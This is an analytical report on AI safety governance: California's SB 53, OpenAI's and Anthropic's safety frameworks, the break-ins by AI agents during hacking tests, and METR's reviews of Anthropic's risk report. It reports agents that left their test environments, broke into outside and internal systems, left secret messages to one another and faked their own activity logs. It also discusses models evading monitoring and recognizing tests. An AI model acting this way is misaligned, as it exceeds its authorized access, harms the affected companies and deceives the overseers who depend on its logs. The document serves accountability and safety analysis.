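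Anthropic faced little legal pressure in 2025. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article posted just before the launch of Opus 4, notes that the US had no binding regulations on the most advanced AI systems. OpenAI faced more legal pressure in 2026 because California's SB 53 by then required large developers to publish a safety framework, and ignoring that framework could bring legal trouble as well as embarrassment. The White House had also just created a voluntary process that let the government examine a new model's cyber abilities for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI told the administration about its plan to delay Astra. If the government then reviewed the model, the review alone could account for most of the 27 days.

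Caution can also serve a company's commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in by a model could have frightened investors. Calling a model "critical" or too dangerous to release also advertises its power. In late August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring and stronger security during model development, much like the measures it had just adopted. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thought such rules could form a "moat" by raising costs for smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might be needed anyway. Commercial interest explains the lobbying better than it explains the stricter security standards, since OpenAI said that meeting them had brought "great cost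 and delays" to its research.

The remaining possibility is that each company had already decided to act. Anthropic openly had, some time before it tested the final version of Opus 4. But it did so because its models were approaching a threshold in its policy, so the policy may have worked by giving staff a reason to start early. This fits Karnofsky's view that the policy helped produce the 2025 safeguards. For OpenAI, an earlier decision explains the two-week training pause but not the rules it added specifically for Astra.

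Internal documents could help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Internal record that would support it |
|---|---|
| The published policy | A decision memo citing the threshold, followed by a change to the launch plan |
| Public or staff alarm | Messages that link the timing of a pause to press coverage, letters from Congress or resignations |
| Legal exposure | Legal advice against an earlier release, or an agreed schedule for a government review |
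| Commercial interest | A forecast that a restricted or later release would earn more or help the share sale |
| A decision already taken | A budget or security plan with the same measures, dated before the threshold became relevant |

For Opus 4, the most useful evidence would be the date Anthropic decided it could not rule out the threshold and the company's last security assessment under the old standard. If that assessment showed that the company already complied, the suspicion about the late change would mostly disappear. For Mythos, minutes of the decision could show whether anyone thought the policy required the restriction.

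For Astra, the release schedule as of August 5 would show how long the delay was, and a log of paused workloads, with a date and reason for each, would show how much of the delay came from the threshold. Some of these records should exist, because OpenAI promises in its framework to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Working schedules would be better evidence than the formal memo, since the writer of a memo that a regulator might read has a reason to cite the policy.

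## California's disclosure law in its first year

Until 2026, an AI company in the United States that broke a promise in its safety framework risked little more than bad press. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a court can hold a company to its own wording. The act took effect on January 1, 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

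### What the act requires

The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives these companies five main duties.

| Duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Describe how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages risks from its own internal use |
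| Follow it | Implement and comply with the framework it has written |
| Justify changes | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material modification |
| Report incidents | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Not mislead | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework |

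The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. They can do this in a system card. If the act had applied in March 2025, Google would probably have broken it by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, assuming the model was large enough to be covered. The act exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google might have argued that the release was experimental, but that would have been hard to defend for a product open to hundreds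 of millions of people.

The act leaves the content of a framework almost entirely to the company, which must describe its approach to ten subjects but chooses the thresholds and safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed up the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. Lawmakers softened the bill late in the process, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempted misleading statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those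 that cause actual harm.

Enforcement depends on someone finding out about a breach. The act's best provision for this bars companies from punishing staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they tell the attorney general, with reasonable cause, that the company has violated the act. These employees can often see whether a company has installed a safeguard on its internal systems, which outsiders can't.

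### A rule the company can rewrite

A company may change its framework at any time, including just before a release that the old version would have blocked. Suppose a framework requires outside testing before every release. On March 1 the company's leaders drop the requirement, on March 2 they release a model without the tests, and on March 31 they publish the new framework with a justification, which meets the 30-day deadline. The act doesn't settle whether the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it. The attorney general could argue that it does, and that any claim on March 2 to be following the framework was misleading.

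California's law doesn't define "material" or require companies to list what they changed. After it took effect, companies still failed to clearly identify about two-thirds of their material changes.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to require more upkeep than California's law, judging by how OpenAI plans to comply with both in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. For both, OpenAI will assess the framework at least every 12 months and publish a changelog with its reasons for material updates. For Europe alone, it will also write a plan to fix any failure to follow the framework, decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and revise a report if the grounds for accepting a model's risk no longer hold. California requires a report only when a company releases a new or substantially modified model, so a report can go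 out of date while people are still using the model.

European enforcement was slower to arrive. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* still described enforcement of the EU's AI Act as coming soon. Companies that want a European framework can also copy METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public-domain example written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the code, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. A framework that covers every expected heading is therefore weak evidence of what its publisher will do.

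### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, one level below "Critical". Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project said OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards it had promised for models rated "High".

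OpenAI required "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before any "large-scale internal deployment" (wide use within the company) of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

The Midas Project read this as applying to every model with that rating. OpenAI replied that it applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI pointed to the phrase "in conjunction with" in the description of the risk, which appears beside the list of safeguards. Other passages in the framework give some support to each side.

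| Passage in the Preparedness Framework | Reading it favors |
|---|---|
| The requirement quoted above | The Midas Project's, because it contains no condition about autonomy |
| The risk described beside it, which arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's, because the danger depends on both abilities |
| A separate rule, under long-range autonomy, that a model rated High in any category needs a report on misalignment safeguards | OpenAI's, though the rule also covers biology and so doesn't make the cybersecurity line redundant |
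| A list of arguments a company can use to show that a misaligned model is safe, including that it can't act autonomously | The Midas Project's, because lack of autonomy appears as a way to meet the requirement rather than an exemption from it |

OpenAI's reading is possible but not the most natural one. An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

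OpenAI had anticipated the objection. In the system card published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous, explained what it had meant, and said it would make this clearer in future versions. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use worked after the fact and so would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on those risks. The argument was therefore over what the framework required and whether the model was autonomous, with little dispute about what protections existed.

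The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. A spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy in those tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. Irregular, an outside security company, also found that the model solved none of its multi-stage attack challenges.

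But the same card reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that its steady progress through them suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's AI testing center saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led rankings of AI models by the length of task they can complete alone.

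OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability. Under the first standard, it would have had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which would have been difficult without a robust test.

### How ambiguity protects the company

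OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Its public steps against OpenAI since then concern that summer's cybersecurity incidents, and no court has ruled on what the framework required in February.

The case shows why making a policy legally binding may not make it much stricter. To win a penalty, the state would have to prove that OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework. If the text has two reasonable meanings, OpenAI can say it complied with one of them. It can also argue that its public claim of compliance was reasonable and made in good faith. The deciding facts, such as what the Safety Advisory Group discussed before the release, are internal to the company.

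Lauren Edelman found that vague employment laws left employers to decide what compliance meant. Under SB 53, the company writes the rule as well as interpreting it. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the company's framework covers a model.

California's disclosure law gives companies a reason to write their frameworks loosely. If a developer promises "no more than 50 employees will use a High-rated model before we install real-time monitoring," any of those employees could prove a breach. Almost no breach could be proved against a developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards, yet both have published a framework and face the same maximum penalty.

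Courts could reduce the advantage of vague drafting. In contract disputes, they often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, but it does require courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A judge could reasonably decide that those purposes include discouraging companies from writing rules too vague to break. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had no clear notice of the stricter reading and that penalties should depend on clear rules.

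Stating an interpretation publicly also limits what a company can say later. In July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Johnston returned to OpenAI's explanation. The agents involved had reportedly worked on their own for days, so he asked where the misalignment safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI could no longer easily say that none of its models had long-range autonomy, although the break-in involved newer models and so doesn't show that the company was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex.

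Johnston pointed out another loophole. A model counts as Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and he said it was unclear whether the flaws used in the break-in were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. Two weeks later, it announced the Astra pause.

### OpenAI's second framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". News coverage reflects the change. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary.

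The two documents define the upper levels of hacking ability in nearly the same words, but OpenAI promises different things when a model reaches those levels.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level of hacking ability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No promise to halt; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
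| Level below it | Specific requirements, including the disputed misalignment safeguards | "Appropriate safety mitigations" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers agents that substantially advance what AI can do | Covers some internal use, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Publication of changes | A change log in the current version, with no deadline for later ones | Changelog and justifications within 30 days |

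The document that OpenAI says is binding omits both of the promises that caused arguments in 2026, on halting development and on misalignment safeguards. A company can have legitimate reasons to keep two documents. It may want its scientists to revise their policy without a lawyer checking whether each experiment creates a legal duty. If everything a company writes becomes enforceable, it also has a reason to promise only the minimum, and a separate legal document lets it keep more ambitious goals in public. But readers may credit the company for the more ambitious document without noticing that the state enforces only the other one.

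The *Frontier Governance Framework* contains some firm commitments. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, to justify that judgment in writing, and to present material changes to a committee of its board. The attorney general could ask a court to penalize OpenAI if it released a model without any written justification. Proving that the risk was unacceptable would be much harder, because OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. National Law Review's summary of the act, *California's SB 53* (2026), advises companies to treat a framework as "a living governance document rather than a static compliance filing". OpenAI's arrangement makes the opposite easier, because the company can change its working policy without changing the legal one.

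It is legally unsettled whether the Preparedness Framework is still enforceable under SB 53. The act defines a framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which fits the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices. But the act requires a company to write and follow "a" framework, and OpenAI has said which one that is. Either way, replacing the designated document in May would not by itself excuse a breach in February.

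Promises outside the designated framework can still have legal force, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. If OpenAI left the promise to halt on its website after secretly deciding to ignore it, that could count as misleading. But if OpenAI meant the promise when it made it, a later change of mind would not make the original statement false.

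OpenAI also made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before they let it restructure as a public benefit corporation, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. OpenAI can't change this agreement alone, whereas it can rewrite its framework if it explains the change within 30 days.

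Anthropic likewise has a separate compliance document, which took over the commitments on security audits from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. If the wording survived, the move may have given those commitments legal force, even though a reader of the policy would think they had disappeared. Anthropic has withdrawn earlier versions of the compliance document, which makes changes to it hard to track. SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep old versions available, so a reader who wants to check a justification against the previous text may need to have saved a copy.

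### Who disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face

The first public disclosure of the July break-in was a Hugging Face blog post on July 16, according to *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). The post said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack on Hugging Face's systems from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

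| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face reports an attack by an autonomous agent |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that two of its models were responsible, one of them unreleased |
| Early August | OpenAI gives more details at Black Hat, a security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, publish an outside review |
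| September | Reuters reports an earlier incident, from May, that OpenAI had not disclosed |

OpenAI's report was unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes how a monitoring tool alerted the company on June 27 and staff decided the test did not need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also disclosed that the agents had reached other external systems, including those of a customer of the computing company Modal Labs, and had broken into some of OpenAI's own.

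These admissions are evidence of candor, because few outsiders could have discovered the June alert. But Alabama had issued a subpoena two days before the report came out, and other states had asked OpenAI to preserve its records. OpenAI had reason to expect that investigators would find the warnings anyway, so it may have given up less by publishing them first than it seems.

The outside review had a narrow scope. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI limited the reviewers to 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Readers therefore learned a good deal about the models' behavior from independent experts, but had to rely mainly on OpenAI for an account of its own conduct.

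In May, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The incident suggests that OpenAI's disclosures depended partly on who else knew. OpenAI spoke about the Hugging Face incident after the victim had gone public, and Mission Local reports that the public learned about the website hijacking from journalists. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, and OpenAI may not have understood the earlier incident at the time. Still, they show why a state might want a legal duty to report.

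### Why the state said no report was due

At a hearing in the state assembly on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office later told Mission Local that the act is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The break-in caused no deaths or physical injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

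The fourth kind of incident requires no harm, but it must meet several conditions, which Arnold and Llerena, who study AI law, examined in July. The model must have used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and done so outside a test designed to produce that behavior. The incident must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

They thought the facts public at the time left it unclear whether there was deception, because nobody had said whether the agents tried to hide their actions. They considered the condition about testing arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to satisfy. Every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage a little, and an intrusion with limited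 losses falls far short of mass casualties.

Later evidence strengthens the case for reporting. METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception than anything known in July. Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR's review appeared. OpenAI may have told his office more in private, but if it didn't, the state judged the incident on incomplete facts. Even with METR's findings, the condition on catastrophic risk would still be in dispute.

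This shows a flaw in the rule's design. Under SB 53, a company has to report only if a model was deceptive and the incident shows greater danger, but the state usually needs information from the company to judge either one. Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on whether the government would learn something important from an event, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard, before anyone gets hurt. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so they have the same flaw.

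Even a report under SB 53 would have given the public very little information. It must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, and it is exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish yearly summaries, using only anonymous, combined data. OpenAI's voluntary report was far more informative than the act would have required.

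The act's rules on internal use might have been more useful before the break-in. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. OpenAI could have used a June summary to warn the state that agents were leaving their test environments, if it had recognized this as a catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't find out whether it gave such a warning, because these summaries are confidential too.

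Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, so an auditor could have had access to OpenAI's safety practices without the limits OpenAI set for METR and Redwood.

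On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor these models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. It would not cover agents that break into their own developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents also did, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger internal security rules.

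### Investigations under older laws

State officials didn't need SB 53 to investigate. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The coalition believed OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Those laws don't require 50 casualties or a deceptive model. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. Members of Congress also demanded key records but got little.

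California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. In its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office alleges in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports his claim that the lack of safeguards led to the break-in. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of making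 deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, a long-established legal claim against conduct that harms the community at large.

The deception claim matters most for the company's published policies. If a court accepts it, a company could face liability even for a safety document it calls voluntary, because the public relied on it. Companies might respond by keeping their promises more carefully or by publishing fewer of them. The suit could also bring out internal records that SB 53 keeps confidential or never requires, including those showing who saw the warnings in May and June and why OpenAI concluded that it had nothing to report.

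## Anthropic's risk report and what an outside reviewer found

Outsiders usually have to guess what a company left out of a safety document. In October 2026, three researchers published a review of Anthropic's latest risk report. They had read the internal version, and they described how the withheld evidence differed from the public evidence. They worked with METR, which had also reviewed the Hugging Face break-in.

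### How Anthropic argued that the risk was low

Anthropic published the report on August 14, 2026, under the policy that had replaced its promise to pause. The 186-page report raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

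The misalignment argument covers models that existed on July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic asked whether such a model, with access to powerful tools inside an organization, might tamper with the organization's systems or decisions and so make a catastrophe more likely. It considered eight ways this could happen, including a model altering the results of safety research, hiding flaws in code for a later model to use, or copying its own weights to outside computers.

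Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about this danger. Five of them concern three kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | How dangerous Anthropic thinks it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

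Anthropic also claims that its list of eight dangers is complete enough and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned. The remaining claim, which supports most of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Anthropic had seen its models misbehave but had not seen them secretly work toward a catastrophe. Not having seen this is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic lists this among the argument's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes.

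The argument about safeguards depends on four claims: a misaligned model would probably try something harmful more than once, some attempts would happen in places Anthropic's monitoring software covers, the software would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the model. If a model made ten attempts and the software had a 20 percent chance of catching each, it would catch at least one about 89 percent of the time. With a 5 percent chance per attempt, that falls to about 40 percent. This calculation uses invented figures and treats the attempts as independent, but a model that had found one blind spot could use it all ten times.

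Anthropic included Claude's review of the assessment. A favorable review adds little when it comes from the kind of model under suspicion, although an unfavorable one would have been informative.

### Agreement with the conclusion, not the argument

The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

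The reason matters because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, so the limits of this year's models won't protect people from next year's, though good safeguards still might. The review came out three months after the date it covers, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

The reviewers also wrote that examples omitted from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the invented case above, learning this would move a reader from the 20 percent figure toward the 5 percent one.

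Some public evidence supports this. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests that an outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet, so they reveal little about how Anthropic monitors its everyday internal work. But they do show that Anthropic could miss a serious incident for months.

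When a company withholds evidence, readers usually can't tell whether seeing it would make them more confident or less. This is true of OpenAI's full report on Astra's safeguards, for example. For Anthropic's monitoring, outsiders now know that the private evidence is a reason to be less confident, even though they haven't seen the examples. They still don't know how much less confident to be, and they have to trust the reviewers' judgment.

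A reviewer can also report that withheld material made no difference. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR had also accepted a conclusion but rejected the argument for it in an earlier review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports of such automation persuaded it. For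 both reviews, a headline saying that METR "agreed" with Anthropic would have been accurate but would have omitted most of METR's findings.

### Who controlled the text

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers made minor changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions.

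Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. Six METR staff received access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

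Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), also states that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators could meet the financial condition and still take some money from the company. Working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment lets a team see much more, but it makes operational independence difficult.

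Personal ties are a separate problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

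Gyges wrote this a month before the review. The reviewers' criticism of the monitoring suggests that social ties did not stop them from publishing an unwelcome finding, though we can't know whether reviewers without those ties would have been harsher. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can only describe a weak control and cannot order the company to fix it, as a bank supervisor could with a bank.

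### More access, more redaction

On November 5, METR published two more reviews, this time using extensive private data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

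| | Misalignment review, October 20 | Research acceleration assessment, November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Private material METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal risk report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto and redaction | Redaction of any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| What readers learn about the gap | Withheld examples made monitoring look weaker | A table describes important evidence METR could and could not discuss |

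Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed, but removed a great deal from the one based on much more access. The greater access helps explain the removals, since a team that sees more confidential information has more to leave out. The two reviews also covered different subjects. A reviewer can describe weak monitoring in general terms, but the evidence on how fast a company's research is moving may consist largely of facts its rivals would like to have.

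The November reviewers could freely state their highest-level conclusions about risk. They also had the right to say whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended heavily on what it removed. If they had lacked that right, readers might have mistaken the published evidence for all the important evidence. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts would be most useful in interpreting such evidence, which they can't do without seeing it.

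### Was the criticism costly?

Anthropic hurt its reputation by letting the October review appear. In the same month that it filed to go public, customers and regulators learned that its monitoring was probably weaker than its own report implied. Rival companies whose monitoring may be worse faced no such comparison.

Publishing the review did Anthropic limited harm because the reviewers accepted the main conclusion. Blocking it would also have been embarrassing so soon after Anthropic had promised not to veto METR's later work. Because a company with a veto can suppress the worst reviews, tolerable published reviews are weaker evidence in its favor.

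Choosing METR again is better evidence of sincerity. By October, METR had already publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, and a company that wanted only reassurance would probably have chosen a gentler reviewer. Anthropic had shown METR drafts a year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Hiring outside evaluators will be weaker evidence in future, because companies have now pledged, in an accord with the White House, to work with them.

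*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, in which Amodei argues that Anthropic's sacrifices are real. His examples of steps that hurt the company commercially include its strong biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and its long safety reports. Calvin had listed conduct that pointed the other way, including Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework, which he said has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, California can't use that framework to make Anthropic keep up the internal monitoring that its risk report relies on.

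In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The company revised that explanation in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

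### What changed at Anthropic

METR's reviews have led Anthropic to revise its documents. After METR reviewed the February version of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, Anthropic sent METR a new version on March 3. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to match, and expected the same after its May review.

The best evidence of a change in conduct comes from the fourth break-in. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR. Preparing for an outside reader was enough to expose a fault that Anthropic's own search had missed, whether or not METR published anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million for Claude to examine. It reported that the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

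Changes that resulted from the October review are harder to find. Anthropic announced its security and alignment improvements in August, linking them to the break-ins, and committed to embedded evaluators in September. The reviewers may have influenced the company privately before they published, since Anthropic read their draft, but the order of events is not evidence that they did. The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, will be a better test, because readers can check whether it contains stronger evidence on monitoring or only describes the same monitoring more carefully.

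### The case for publishing the evidence

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with established rules, but Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that AI safety has no equivalent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a personal essay from September, she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those particular tests. The companies' safety claims are also too general to confirm or refute.

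Cotra concludes that outside investigators should spend less effort checking companies' claims and more producing evidence. They should form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying data as possible. Readers would still have to trust that investigators weren't lying, but not that they had made every difficult judgment correctly.

She expects three benefits. Rival companies could copy safety methods that work, which is hard now because published documents lack practical detail and private sharing is legally and socially awkward. Independent scientists, who unlike company staff have little to gain from faster development, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

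The October review supports the last point. Jurkovic and colleagues' finding about monitoring is based on examples that readers can't examine. Another expert might consider them trivial, or so serious that "low" is the wrong rating. Neither readers who share Gyges' doubts about METR nor those who trust it can check how serious the examples are.

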